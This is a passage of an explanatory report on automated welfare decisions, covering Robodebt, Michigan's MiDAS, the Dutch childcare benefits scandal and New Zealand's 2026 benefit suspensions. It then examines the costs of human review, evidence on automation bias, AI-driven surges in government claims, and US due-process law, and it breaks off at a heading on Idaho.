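The savings target explains the scale of Robodebt better than suspicion of claimants does. Officials had suspected claimants for decades, and staff had sometimes used income averaging before. But recovering the sum in the 2015 budget required far more debts than staff could check. The target didn't force the government to break the law, because ministers could have asked Parliament to change it or accepted a smaller saving. Departmental lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging would need new legislation, yet the proposal that went to cabinet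 said it would not.

### Michigan's unemployment system

Michigan's unemployment agency replaced its decades-old computer system in October 2013 with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which cost about $47 million. Around the same time, it cut its staff by about 400 people, or about a third. The state expected the new system to cost less to run and to catch more fraud. Fraud cases also brought in money, because a person who committed fraud had to repay the benefits with interest and pay a penalty of up to four times the amount.

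Before MiDAS, an employee decided whether a mismatch between a claimant's statements and an employer's records amounted to fraud. MiDAS could make that decision without an employee. It sent the claimant a short multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account they had stopped using when their benefits ended. If no answer arrived within ten days, MiDAS recorded the case as fraud.

It also spread a worker's quarterly pay evenly across the weeks of the quarter, the same mistake Robodebt made with annual pay. Someone who worked for the first half of a quarter and claimed benefits for the second half therefore seemed to have hidden earnings. Fraud requires intent, and neither an unanswered questionnaire nor averaged pay can prove it.

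The state later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that MiDAS had made without human involvement and found that 93% were wrong. It also reviewed about 31,000 findings in which an employee had played some part, and 44% of those were wrong. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much the employees helped. But an error rate of 44% suggests that the employees either did not or could not check very carefully.

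Lawyers for claimants noticed the pattern first, and a group of them sued in federal court in 2015. The agency stopped making fully automatic fraud findings that year. It refunded about $21 million, and a separate class action ended in a $20 million settlement in 2022. By then the state had seized some people's wages and tax refunds, and some people had gone bankrupt.

Money played a larger part in Michigan's case than staff savings alone would suggest. The fund that received the penalties grew from about $3 million to more than $69 million in little over a year, so false fraud findings looked like success in the agency's accounts. Michigan also needed to replace its old computers, and the federal government was pressing states to reduce improper payments after the recession. Those reasons could explain why it bought new software, but not why it let the software decide that people had committed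 fraud without anyone reading their files.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays parents part of their childcare costs in advance and checks later whether they were entitled to the money. In 2013 journalists revealed that gangs had registered Bulgarians in the Netherlands to collect benefits and then sent them home. Politicians demanded a crackdown. The government gave the tax authority extra money to fight benefit fraud, on condition that the work pay for itself through the benefits it stopped or recovered.

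That condition gave managers a reason to count stopped payments as results. Clearing an honest family produced no saving, but wrongly stopping its benefit counted as one until the family won the money back, which often took years.

A risk model scored applications, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. The model was a learning system, unlike the fixed rules in the other three cases, and for years it treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. The Dutch data protection authority later ruled this unlawful. Officials did not know why the model had chosen the applications they reviewed, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021).

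An official remained in the process but had almost no room to judge whether the consequences were fair. The tax authority interpreted the law to mean that a parent who could not document all of their childcare costs lost the whole year's benefit. For example, a parent who received €10,000 in benefits towards costs of €12,000 but could prove only €11,500 of those costs had to repay the full €10,000, while a proportionate correction would have been about €417. In some investigations, the authority also stopped payments to every parent who used a particular childminding agency without examining each family's case.

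The parents' lawyer, Eva González Pérez, fought these decisions for years. The national ombudsman criticised the treatment of one group of families in 2017, and reporters and two members of parliament then uncovered much of the rest. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published its findings as *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice"), and the cabinet resigned the next month.

The government has recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and promised each at least €30,000. These minimum payments total over €1.2 billion, and the full cost of redress is several times higher because many families lost far more.

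Suspicion and a harsh reading of the law would probably have caused this disaster on their own. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, so even an official with plenty of time and no savings target would have had to apply it. The demand that fraud work pay for itself made matters worse by rewarding the authority for continuing. The affair is therefore a poor example of software replacing staff to save money, although critics of automation often cite it as one. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decisions, published a commentary that groups it with Robodebt and blames the drive to automate for cost savings.

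### New Zealand's annual reviews

New Zealand's problems began with a small saving on housing. In its 2024 budget, the government decided to count all of people's income from boarders when calculating their housing subsidies. The Ministry of Social Development, which pays benefits, therefore needed to know who had boarders, but it had no regular way of asking.

The Ministry of Social Development's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2025) proposed reviewing about 332,000 people at least once a year. About 225,000 of these reviews would be extra, and the ministry expected them to reduce benefit spending by NZ$238 million over five years. It said it lacked the capacity to do the reviews by hand, so it wanted software to do as much of the work as possible.

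The ministry gave the same figure of NZ$238 million whether software or staff did the reviews, because the money would have come from reviewing more people. It never costed the option of using staff. Its own quality panel pointed out that the ministry had no data on how many staff the reviews would need or how much automation would save.

By a rough estimate, the expected saving might have covered the cost of human reviewers. If each review took an hour and an official could spend 1,500 hours a year on reviews, the ministry would need about 220 people. At NZ$100,000 a year each, they would cost NZ$110 million over five years, less than half the expected saving. The review time and salary are guesses, and hiring and training that many people would have taken time.

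But the ministry couldn't use the money it saved on benefits to hire staff unless the cabinet agreed. Benefits and staff came from different budgets, as sailors' pay and ship repairs did in the US Navy. Even the automated version, which needed about NZ$13 million for computers and staff, required the cabinet's agreement to move the money.

Parliament passed the law in about five weeks in mid-2025, and it took effect in March 2026. The ministry sends people the information it holds about them and asks whether it is still correct. What happens next depends on the reply:

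- If the person says nothing has changed, the software usually continues the benefit.
- If the person reports a change, a member of staff works out the new entitlement.
- If the person doesn't reply in time, the software suspends the benefit.

The New Zealand Parliament's *Social Security (Mandatory Reviews) Amendment Bill* required that the ministry "must suspend" benefits when someone failed to provide the information, so staff could not make exceptions just because a suspension seemed unfair, though they could give people more time or excuse them from a review for certain reasons. The bill also let the ministry skip reviews when its computer system broke down, but did not specify what should happen if staff fell behind.

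### Forms that nobody had processed

Staff fell behind. The Ministry of Social Development expected about a third of the people who replied to report a change, but about 80% did, according to its *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026). Staff therefore had more than twice as many changes to handle as expected. Their work also increased because fewer people than expected used the online forms and a fault stopped email alerts from going out.

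The software suspended payments to some people who had returned their forms in time, because nobody had processed the forms before the deadline. This happened to 2,460 people on a main benefit and 11,990 people who received other assistance, such as help with rent. The ministry had carried out about 137,000 reviews by September, so it wrongly suspended payments for roughly one person in ten. Some had their payments restored before the next one was due and lost nothing. The average arrears were NZ$390 for people on a main benefit and NZ$140 for the others.

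A separate error affected 16,270 pensioners and veterans. The law listed the payments that the ministry must not suspend, but the list left out the Winter Energy Payment, which helps people heat their homes. When some pensioners missed the deadline for reviewing another benefit, they lost this payment too.

An employee raised the winter payment error on 30 April, two days after the payments began, but senior leaders did not learn its full extent until 13 August, according to News Wire's *Winter energy payment error was raised inside MSD in April* (2026), an AI-written summary of the ministry's review. In the meantime, managers told staff and claimants that the system was working as the law required. Some human oversight remained, since staff noticed the problem, but they couldn't get anyone to stop it.

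The ministry couldn't count the wrongful suspensions caused by the backlog using its central records, so staff had to open 51,000 files one by one. The ministry repaid everyone it had identified, for errors totalling $2.5m (*Review into benefit botch-up finds payment errors of $2.5m*, Otago Daily Times). The law doesn't allow compensation for a wrongly suspended benefit, so people who had borrowed money or paid late fees had to bear those costs themselves.

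### Did job cuts cause the errors?

The ministry blames the drafting mistake and its poor forecast of the workload. In *MSD errors just the beginning as the impact of cuts is felt* (2026), the Public Service Association blames government cuts of more than 700 ministry jobs, almost a tenth of the workforce, over three years. The association is the country's largest trade union, and its members at the ministry were on strike the day before it published this.

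The two explanations fit different errors. More staff would not have prevented the winter payment error, because the law required the suspensions, so haste is the better explanation. According to the Labour Party's *Luxon and Upston need to apologise to Kiwis*, the government skipped the select committee stage, where outsiders could have commented on the bill. Labour was campaigning against the government at the time, but a committee that heard from pensioners' groups might well have spotted the missing payment.

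The union has a stronger argument about the backlog. The ministry cleared it in mid-August and says it has assigned more resources to the reviews. But the workload was 2.4 times what the ministry had planned for, and a tenth more staff would probably have fallen behind too if managers had planned around the same forecast. The cuts mattered mostly because they left no spare staff when the forecast was wrong. The ministry could also have protected claimants, however few staff it had, by programming the software not to suspend anyone whose form had arrived.

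### A wider law and 8,700 fewer posts

In May 2026, after staff had warned about the error but before senior leaders knew how serious it was, the government extended automation. The Ministry of Social Development's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026) explains that the ministry could previously use automated decisions only for particular purposes. The new law lets it approve an automated system to make "any decision" under the provisions it specifies, with safeguards. The law also adds more benefits to the annual reviews and lets the software suspend payments when people don't send medical evidence on time.

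The ministry expects this law and the 2025 one to save a combined NZ$158 million over five years, after operating costs. It attributes direct savings to only one part of the new law, about NZ$20.5 million from checking whether 18-year-olds are still dependent on their parents. The rest of the new law mainly saves staff time.

The government has a reasonable case. The ministry makes millions of decisions a year, and many require only a check that a condition still holds. A machine can apply a clear rule to everyone in the same way. Work and Income's *Modernising our processes*, a page by the ministry's benefits service, says that automated decisions follow set criteria where no discretion is needed, do not use generative AI, and will not replace conversations with staff when people need them. The National Party's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026), a statement by the social development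 minister, Louise Upston, adds that the law doesn't change who is eligible for help. Annual reviews can also raise payments as well as reduce them, since older benefits that nobody had reviewed for years may have been too low.

Critics worry more about how broad the power to automate is than about its use for simple renewals. The Privacy Commissioner's office supported the stronger safeguards but remained concerned about a general power to automate. CCS Disability Action's *A machine should never decide if a disabled person survives* (2026) objects that the law passed without public submissions and that the government expects it to reduce benefit payments by NZ$55 million over four years. It also cites the Human Rights Commission's warning that skipping the select committee removed a chance to test the safeguards. Simple rules can also produce bad results, as happened with the automatic suspensions.

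Ten days before the law passed, the finance minister, Nicola Willis, announced a much larger savings target. The government would cut about 8,700 public service posts, or 14%, by mid-2029 and save NZ$2.4 billion, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. The Spinoff reported that most agencies would lose 2% of their operating budgets in the first year and 5% in each of the next two. Those cuts add up to almost 12%. In 1News' *Thousands of public service jobs to go, major Govt shake-up announced* (2026), Willis argued that AI would give better value for money and that too many government back offices were relics of the 1980s. She said the savings would pay for health, schools, defence and police, according to Newstalk ZB.

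Allen, Boston and Macaulay (2026), in *The push for a smaller public service*, doubt that AI can make up for so many lost jobs and say it is far from certain that fewer staff and more AI will give taxpayers better value. The Public Service Association, in *Government Cuts* (2026), accepts that AI can make officials more productive, but argues that no country has evidence of AI replacing them on this scale.

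The 8,700 target cannot have caused the 2025 law, which Parliament had passed a year earlier. The cuts had also barely begun when the errors occurred. On 30 June 2026 the public service had 63,912 full-time posts, 2% more than a year earlier, according to official figures quoted by Poole (2026) in *Hot off the Press on the SIZE of the Public Service*. The cuts may now grow. Before the November election, cabinet papers suggested that meeting the cap of 55,000 might require cutting more than 11,000 jobs, as Tilo (2026) reported in *NZ public service chiefs told to model 15% staff cuts*. The Straits Times (2026), in *Bruising election result may push New Zealand ruling party further right*, expected more spending cuts if the governing parties stayed in power.

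The ministry expected software to complete about two-thirds of the replies, but it could complete only about a fifth. A similar mistake could do more damage next time if agencies cut posts on the assumption that software will handle most cases.

### Where the reviewers stayed

Some savings programmes have kept people in decisions, and even hired more of them. Britain overpaid roughly one pound in eight of Universal Credit, its main working-age benefit, in 2022–23. From 2022 the Department for Work and Pensions recruited thousands of staff to check claims one by one under a programme called Targeted Case Review. A reviewer may ask for bank statements and speak to the claimant before correcting a payment.

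The department kept people in this work because it expected each reviewer to save more than they cost. Much of the lost money also involves facts that government databases record badly, such as whether a claimant has savings or lives with a partner. An official who can ask questions will find out more about these than software that compares records. The department has also used a machine-learning model to flag suspicious requests for advance payments, but it leaves the decision to staff.

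New Zealand kept staff in some of its reviews for similar reasons. Under the May 2026 law, a person must look at a case before the benefit continues if the claimant has reported no change in certain costs or income for three years. The same applies to some people who receive only supplementary benefits and say they have no income. The ministry says this protects the accuracy of payments and helps secure compliance. But when a claimant doesn't reply, the software suspends the benefit without anyone looking at the case.

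New Zealand requires a human check when the state might pay too much, but not when it might wrongly stop paying. Budget pressure can explain both choices. A reviewer who finds an overpayment saves the ministry money, while one who prevents a wrongful suspension leaves it paying both the reviewer's salary and the benefit. Britain's Targeted Case Review fits this pattern because it exists mainly to reduce overpayments, though its reviewers also correct underpayments.

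Agencies can also have reasons other than money to keep reviewers. In its 2025 plan, the New Zealand ministry decided that a person would handle every review of the Emergency Benefit, even if the claimant reported no change. The ministry pays this benefit at its discretion to people in hardship who qualify for nothing else, and it says it automates only decisions that need no discretion. That is probably why it kept a person on these reviews, although automating them would have saved money.

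| Scheme | Savings expected | Human step lost or kept | Errors | How they surfaced | Redress | Would other causes have been enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | A$1.7 billion over five years | Lost: staff checking payslips | A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts, about 433,000 people | Complaints, tribunal rulings, court case | A$751 million refunded, A$587 million in settlements | Probably not on this scale |
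| MiDAS, Michigan | Lower running costs, more fraud recovered | Lost: an employee judging intent | 93% of 22,427 fully automatic findings | Claimants' lawyers | About $41 million | Perhaps for new software, not for automatic guilt |
| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | Fraud work had to pay for itself | Lost: judgement of what was proportionate | More than 40,000 recognised victims | Lawyer, ombudsman, press, members of parliament | Several billion euros | Probably, through suspicion and harsh law |
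| Annual reviews, New Zealand | NZ$238 million over five years, by the 2025 estimate | Lost: a look at the file before suspension | 14,450 suspensions from the backlog, 16,270 winter payments | Staff and claimants | About NZ$2.5 million in arrears from the backlog, plus winter payments | Yes for winter payments, less clearly for the backlog |
| Targeted Case Review, Britain | More in stopped overpayments than reviewers cost | Kept: staff checking each claim | Not comparable | Not comparable | Not comparable | Not applicable |

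## Why does the remaining human check weaken as caseloads grow?

An agency can have a person review every decision and still lose most of the checking that person is there to do. Once software prepares the decisions, reviewers' time is almost the only cost left to cut, and each reviewer has many more cases to get through.

### What is left to cut

Suppose an official costs $60 an hour, close to the Roosevelt Institute's figure for American public administrators, and takes 30 minutes to decide a case, so each case costs $30. Now suppose AI drafts the decision for $0.10 and the official reviews the draft in five minutes. The review costs $5, which is 98% of the new total of $5.10.

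An agency with a million cases a year would cut its spending from $30 million to $5.1 million, of which only $100,000 would go to AI. If the finance ministry then asked for another 10% cut, the agency would have to save $510,000, and most of that would have to come from the reviewers. It could, for example, shorten each review from five minutes to about four and a half. After five such rounds, a review would last about three minutes, without anyone having decided that three minutes was enough.

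Even without a savings target, human review's share of the cost would grow if officials' pay kept rising, as Baumol predicted, and computing kept getting cheaper.

These figures leave out the cost of building and maintaining the system. If that came to $2 million a year, reviews would make up about 70% of the total instead of 98%. They would still be the largest item, and shortening them is probably easier than renegotiating a software contract.

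The official's caseload, the number of cases one person must handle in a given time, also changes. Someone who works 1,500 hours a year can decide 3,000 cases at 30 minutes each, or review 18,000 at five minutes each. The caseload grows sixfold even if the public sends in no more applications.

### When a check is worth its cost

It isn't always sensible to review every case, because officials could spend the time on something else. A simple rule is to check a case if

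*p* × *d* × *H* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the draft decision is wrong, *d* is the chance that the reviewer catches the error, *H* is the harm a wrong decision does, and *c* is the cost of the review. The left side is the average harm that one review prevents.

| Situation | Chance of error | Chance of catching it | Harm the agency counts | Average harm prevented | Cost of review | Does review pay? |
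|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | 50% | $1,000 | $10 | $5 | Yes |
| Agency counts 30% of the harm | 2% | 50% | $300 | $3 | $5 | No |
| Software makes fewer errors | 0.5% | 50% | $1,000 | $2.50 | $5 | No |

An agency may be right to stop reviewing when its software rarely makes mistakes. If a review costs $5 and prevents $2.50 of harm, the official could do more good elsewhere. But an agency that counts only 30% of the harm would also skip a $5 review that prevents $10 of harm, because it would value the benefit at $3. The people it deals with would bear the loss.

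Agencies easily overlook harm that falls on others. If an agency wrongly stops a benefit, the claimant may fall behind on rent, and a tribunal with its own budget may have to hear the appeal. Overpayments, which New Zealand's welfare ministry tried to avoid, are a loss to the agency itself.

Outsiders will find it hard to tell which reason an agency had, since it can point to a low error rate either way. If people stop checking cases altogether, the agency itself won't know its error rate or notice when a change in the law or a new group of applicants makes the software less accurate. Checking a random sample is a cheap way to keep track. Rereading one case in a hundred for 30 minutes each would cost the agency in the example $300,000 a year, or 30 cents per case when spread over all its cases.

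An average error rate can also hide a group of cases that still need a reviewer. Suppose the software is wrong in 0.2% of simple cases, which make up nine-tenths of the total, and in 3.2% of the rest. The average is 0.5%, so reviewing every case costs more than the harm it prevents. But reviewing only the difficult tenth costs $5 per case reviewed and prevents $16 of harm.

The rule can also make a hasty review look worthwhile. A one-minute review costs $1, so at a 2% error rate it is worth the cost if it catches just over 5% of errors. But if one minute catches 10% of errors and five minutes catch 50%, shortening the review saves the agency $4 a case and causes $8 more harm. Managers can see the savings in their accounts but can't easily see the harm, because the records look the same whether an official read a file carefully or approved it unread.

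### Half the time per patent

The best evidence that reviewers find fewer problems when they have less time comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Its examiners decide whether an invention is new and not obvious, mainly by searching earlier patents and publications. They spend about 19 hours on an average application, and the office expects them to work faster after each promotion. In artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, examiners get 45.1 hours per application at the junior grade GS-7 and 23.4 hours at the senior grade GS-14.

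Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed about 9,000 examiners through these promotions, using more than a million applications from roughly a decade. They compared each examiner with the same person at an earlier grade, so it doesn't matter that some examiners are stricter than others. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical group, so promoted examiners probably weren't just given better inventions to assess.

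As patent examiners rose from GS-7 to GS-14, their time per application roughly halved and the share of applications they granted rose by 10 to 19 percentage points. The lower estimate adjusts for years of experience. The patent office granted 68% of all applications in the data. Examiners with less time also searched less and made fewer objections that an invention was obvious, which are especially slow to write.

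The extra patents seem to have been weaker. Inventors who received an American patent from a promoted examiner were less likely to win protection from the European and Japanese offices, which have similar standards but spend more on each application.

Promotions to the two highest steps cut the time examiners get and also let them sign off some or all of their own work, so less supervision could explain part of the rise in grant rates there. But grant rates also rose after the lower promotions, which cut time without changing supervision.

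Examiners in a hurry granted more patents instead of making mistakes in both directions because the law requires them to grant a patent unless they can give reasons for refusing it. Finding those reasons takes time. An official who reviews an AI draft is in a similar position, since approving it may take one click while rejecting it means working out what is wrong and writing something better.

Frakes and Wasserman later applied something like the review rule to the whole patent office. According to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, they estimated that doubling examination time would cost $660 million a year and save more than $900 million. About $600 million of the savings would come from fewer lawsuits and other challenges to bad patents, and the rest from fewer rounds of correspondence with applicants. The estimate assumes that the office could hire enough good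 examiners and that they would use the extra time as junior examiners do now.

The legal scholar Mark Lemley argued in 2001 that quick patent examination was sensible because companies license or fight over only a minority of patents, and examining those few thoroughly when a dispute arises is cheaper than examining them all thoroughly at the start. The same argument could justify light review of AI decisions followed by a careful hearing for anyone who complains. It works better for patents, though, because a company facing a bad patent can usually afford a lawyer, while someone who has just lost a benefit often can't.

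### Judges, asylum officials and disability claims

Appeals judges are a closer parallel to officials who review AI drafts, because they check decisions that someone else has made. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government sped up deportation cases, and tens of thousands of immigration appeals reached the federal appeals courts. The Second and Ninth Circuits received most of them, and their caseloads rose by more than 40%. *Lightened Scrutiny* (Huang, 2011) examines what happened to the ordinary civil appeals in those two courts, on subjects such as copyright and civil rights.

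The two courts began to overturn lower courts' civil rulings less often, although those rulings were unrelated to the immigration cases. This was partly because the two courts dismissed more appeals before a panel considered them, but judges also overturned fewer of the rulings they did consider. The Second Circuit had a similar decline a few years earlier, when five of its thirteen seats were vacant. The lower courts hadn't suddenly improved, so people probably lost appeals that they would have won in a quieter year, though Huang can't show that the rulings the judges left standing were wrong.

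*An inspection of asylum casework June to October 2023* reports that managers at Britain's Home Office had "sacrificed" routine quality checks on interviews and decisions to increase productivity while trying to clear a backlog of older claims. It also reports that 22% of all decisions since June 2022 were withdrawals, where the claim ends without a ruling on whether the person needs protection. Only one of these had gone through a formal quality check. The inspectors warned that poor refusals could lengthen the queue for appeals, which would cancel some of the time saved.

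Pressure can also make officials more generous. Because of a long interruption in hiring judges, the wait for disability hearings at the US Social Security Administration grew from 10.7 months in 2004 to 15.6 months in 2007. The agency then let senior attorneys approve claims on the written evidence, while refusals still needed a hearing. These approvals reached 45,000 in 2010, and some administrators believed that the policy had raised the overall approval rate (Hoynes, Maestas and Strand, 2023, *Social Security Disability Reform and Implications for Employment*).

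Busy officials tend towards whatever closes a case with the least work, whether that favours the state or the public. At the patent office that was a grant, and in the asylum system it was often a withdrawal. When AI drafts the decisions, accepting the draft takes the least work.

### Do officials trust the machine too much?

Officials may also accept a machine's output too readily even when they have time to check it, a tendency researchers call automation bias. A caseworker may miss a problem because the software raised no alert, or may follow the software's advice even though the file contradicts it.

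Experts doing their own jobs seem less prone to automation bias than the public is. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers, who earn more by working quickly and had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The other four all used experts on tasks that matched their work.

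In a similar test, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with members of the public on a task where an AI system sometimes gave wrong advice. On easy questions, the predicted chance of following wrong advice was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after accounting for age, sex, experience with AI and performance in practice rounds. Participants learned how well they had done in the practice rounds, but officials in a busy office seldom get such feedback.

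Officials may instead be selective about the advice they follow. *'Just like I thought'* tested a mock predictive policing system on Dutch police officers, who followed its recommendations when these matched their own professional judgement. Explaining the recommendations did not affect the officers' trust. Officers can therefore catch a machine's error if it strikes them as odd, but they are unlikely to catch one they would have made themselves.

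In two experiments on predictions about teachers' performance, participants were no more inclined to follow an algorithm than a human expert when other evidence contradicted the prediction. But they were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to an ethnic minority that people often stereotype negatively. Human review adds little protection when the reviewer shares the model's bias.

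The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong labels when doing so took extra effort. Of these experiments, this one is closest to the situation of an official with a long queue, because it varied how much work a correction required as well as who was checking.

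Green surveyed 41 policy documents that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms, and found that these policies have little basis in evidence. Automation bias can persist even after people are trained and explicitly told to verify the output. Explaining an algorithm's advice can make people trust it more when it is wrong. Officials may also lose the skill to decide cases themselves once software does most of the deciding.

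People also overrule algorithms when the algorithms are right. Green cites evidence that American judges regularly reject a risk assessment's advice to release a defendant before trial, and that they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Such mistakes can cancel out the benefit of a review. In the starting example, a review prevents an average of $10 of harm. If reviewers also turn 1% of correct decisions into wrong ones, each causing the same $1,000 of harm, they add an average of $9.80 of harm per case. The net benefit of a $5 review is then 20 cents.

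Green therefore thinks that oversight rules give governments a "false sense of security" about flawed software. The rules also let agency leaders and suppliers pass the blame to the official who clicked "approve". An agency under budget pressure could find this convenient, because it can cut review to a few seconds and still say that a person made the decision.

His case against human reviewers is probably too sweeping, given the later results for cadets and for experts doing their own work. But the people who checked well in those studies knew the task and had a reason to get it right, and a growing caseload takes away the time they need to use that knowledge. None of these studies tested the same officials reviewing AI drafts at five minutes a case and then at one. The patent study measured the effect of time but didn't involve AI, and most of the experiments that measured responses to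 AI didn't include a growing caseload.

### When claims become cheap to write

Members of the public can also use AI, which can raise caseloads even if an agency keeps all its staff. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) defines agentic flooding as a surge in the volume or complexity of requests that is caused by AI agents and substantially strains a service. Its definition of an agent includes ordinary chatbots that can search the web.

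Caseloads grow mainly because people no longer need much time or legal knowledge to write a convincing claim. A tenant who would once have given up on a complicated form can ask a chatbot to explain the rules and draft the letter. Companies that submit claims for a share of the payout have a similar incentive to use AI.

Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 possible cases, in 11 countries, of AI changing demand for government services. A language model helped them search 13 areas of government in 12 countries, starting from 2,288 services, and a person checked every case they kept. Each case needed a plausible way for AI to make requests easier, evidence that demand had changed, and a public statement linking the change to AI. Government officials made that link in 58 cases. In the other 26, only outside sources such as news organisations or professional journals made it.

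About 60% of the cases involved more requests, 90% involved more complex ones, and half involved both. Some German social courts, which hear benefit disputes, largely attribute a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-written claims, and some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. In Brazil, people have tried to get disability benefits with fake medical certificates made with AI. But most people in the data seem to have acted in good faith.

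Longer requests weaken human review more than the number of requests suggests. At a 2% error rate and a 50% chance of catching errors, a review prevents an average of $10 of harm, so it costs more than it saves once it takes more than ten minutes. If claimants send twice as many pages, a review may take ten minutes instead of five, while the AI system's extra reading may cost only a few cents. The agency then has a stronger reason to let the software read the file and have the official read only its summary.

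Easier complaints could also push an agency to review decisions more carefully. Someone who can write an appeal in five minutes is more likely to challenge a wrong decision, so the agency has to deal with more of its own mistakes. But people can appeal against correct decisions just as easily, and better review wouldn't prevent those appeals. Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that claimants in the German courts had become more likely to win.

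The data can't show how common flooding is or how much of it AI caused. Schmitz and colleagues looked only for positive cases, and only 25 of the 84 have figures for volume over time. In some of those, the increase began before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. An agency that has lost staff also has a reason to blame its backlog on AI. Schmitz and colleagues reply that so many separate bodies are unlikely to have made the same mistake, but officials everywhere have read the same news about AI. Schmitz and colleagues may also have missed cases, since a short online form filled in by a chatbot looks like any other.

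The effects so far have been judged moderate. Governments responded explicitly in 56% of the cases. In 14 cases they made it harder to submit requests, which is quick but tends to deter poorer people and those less used to computers. In 21 cases they introduced their own AI tools for tasks such as analysing public comments or detecting fake certificates. Hiring more people would preserve human review, but tight budgets often rule it out.

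A surge in claims is not necessarily bad, because some of the new claimants were entitled to help all along, like the people who missed out on Social Security when local offices lost staff in the 1980s. But governments often budget on the assumption that many eligible people won't apply. If AI helps them apply, the gap between what the state has promised and what it has set aside will widen.

### Can AI check AI?

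Governments could also use AI to check decisions, if checking is the expensive part. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that AI could make government easier to oversee. Courts, legislators and the public could use it to search huge records and find the assumptions behind a decision. Agencies would document how they tested each system, and judges would check the quality of that testing. Because one evaluation can cover many decisions, the cost of oversight would grow more slowly than the number of decisions.

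The arithmetic supports Caputo. If a thorough test of a system costs $500,000, it costs $50 per decision at an agency that makes 10,000 decisions and 5 cents at one that makes 10 million. American federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 as high-impact. A government could realistically test 445 systems, but rereading every decision they affect would take a huge number of officials.

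AI could also check individual cases. Suppose a second system reads every draft for $0.10 and flags 5% of them, including 60% of the wrong ones. An official then spends 20 minutes on each flagged case and catches 90% of the errors among them. Checking costs an average of $1.10 a case instead of $5, and it catches 54% of errors instead of 50%. The official also has time to read the file properly, which five-minute reviewers don't.

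The calculation depends on the second system detecting the first one's errors. If both rely on the same model, the same data or the same incorrect interpretation of the law, they may make the same mistakes. A program that used Robodebt's method to check Robodebt's debts would have confirmed nearly all of them. The most harmful errors are often of this kind, because they affect everyone in the same situation.

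Social Security's disability hearings offer some evidence that supervision can work without rereading every case. From about 2010 the agency used data on past decisions to find judges who approved or refused unusually many claims, and it reviewed an average of 99 cases for each judge it examined. It also retrained judges and gave them software for comparing their decisions with those of other judges. The share of appeals that succeeded fell by 22 percentage points from its peak of 69% in 2008. Hoynes and colleagues attribute 28% to 36% of the fall, or roughly six to eight points, to these reforms.

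That is a large effect for a modest amount of checking, though people did the supervising, with help from fairly simple software. It also shows why supervisors need oversight too. Hoynes and colleagues found that refusal led some applicants to work more, but most of those refused didn't return to work, and the study doesn't establish how many of them had deserved a pension. An agency with a savings target could use the same methods to push its officials towards refusals and describe the result as greater consistency.

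Governments have not yet gone very far with AI supervision. In the vast majority of flooding cases where governments responded with AI, Schmitz and colleagues found that the tools handled a single step of the process. They also note that AI agents remain difficult to evaluate on government work. Caputo argues that existing systems could support his basic proposal, with testing in each area, but he considers reliable checks on whether a decision was right more speculative.

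Even cheap oversight needs some staff, and agencies don't always keep them. The IRS's AI governance team lost most of its capacity in 2025. The team was tiny compared with the workforce it served, so keeping it would probably have been justified under the review rule.

Training and testing an AI checker also requires correct answers. A benefits office learns whether a decision was right mostly when a person investigates it or a claimant appeals. If the office dismisses its reviewers, it will have fewer such answers and will find it harder to tell whether the checker works. A team that fully investigates a random sample of cases would continue to supply them, at about 30 cents a case in the earlier example.

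## Can the law keep a human check in place when money is short?

An agency that could save money by dropping its human reviewers may have a legal duty to keep them. The extent of that duty depends on the country and the kind of decision. American courts consider the cost of a safeguard when they decide whether the government must provide it.

### How American courts count the cost

The US Constitution forbids the government to take someone's property without due process, and courts treat a benefit someone already receives as a kind of property. In Goldberg v. Kelly (1970), the Supreme Court ruled that welfare recipients must get a hearing before their payments stop, because they may have nothing else to live on while they wait. Six years later, the Court declined to extend this right to people on disability benefits.

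George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 he filled in a questionnaire about his health, and the state agency, after consulting his doctor and a psychiatrist, told him it thought his disability had ended. He disagreed in writing, but the payments stopped after July. Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, wrote for the Supreme Court that judges should weigh three things when they decide how much procedure a person is due:

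1. What the person stands to lose.
2. The risk that the existing procedure produces a wrong decision, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce that risk.
3. The government's interest, including the money and administrative effort the safeguard would take.

This is close to the rule that a review is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than it costs, except that a court counts all of the claimant's loss. A judge therefore has a reason to require a review that an agency would skip because it looks only at its own budget. Judges don't calculate this, though, and two judges can weigh the same facts differently.

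Eldridge lost by six votes to two, according to FindLaw, a legal information site. Disability benefits, unlike welfare, don't depend on being poor, and Powell thought officials could judge medical reports fairly well on paper. He also worried that if payments continued until a hearing, nearly everyone would ask for one, and the government would rarely get its money back from those who lost. He wrote that cost alone could not settle the matter, but that money spent on people who probably weren't entitled to it might "come out of the pockets of the deserving".

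In its ruling, the court accepted that someone who wrongly lost a benefit could go without it for more than a year. Claimants first had to ask the state agency to reconsider, and a hearing decision then took 10 to 11 months.

### An automated cut in Idaho

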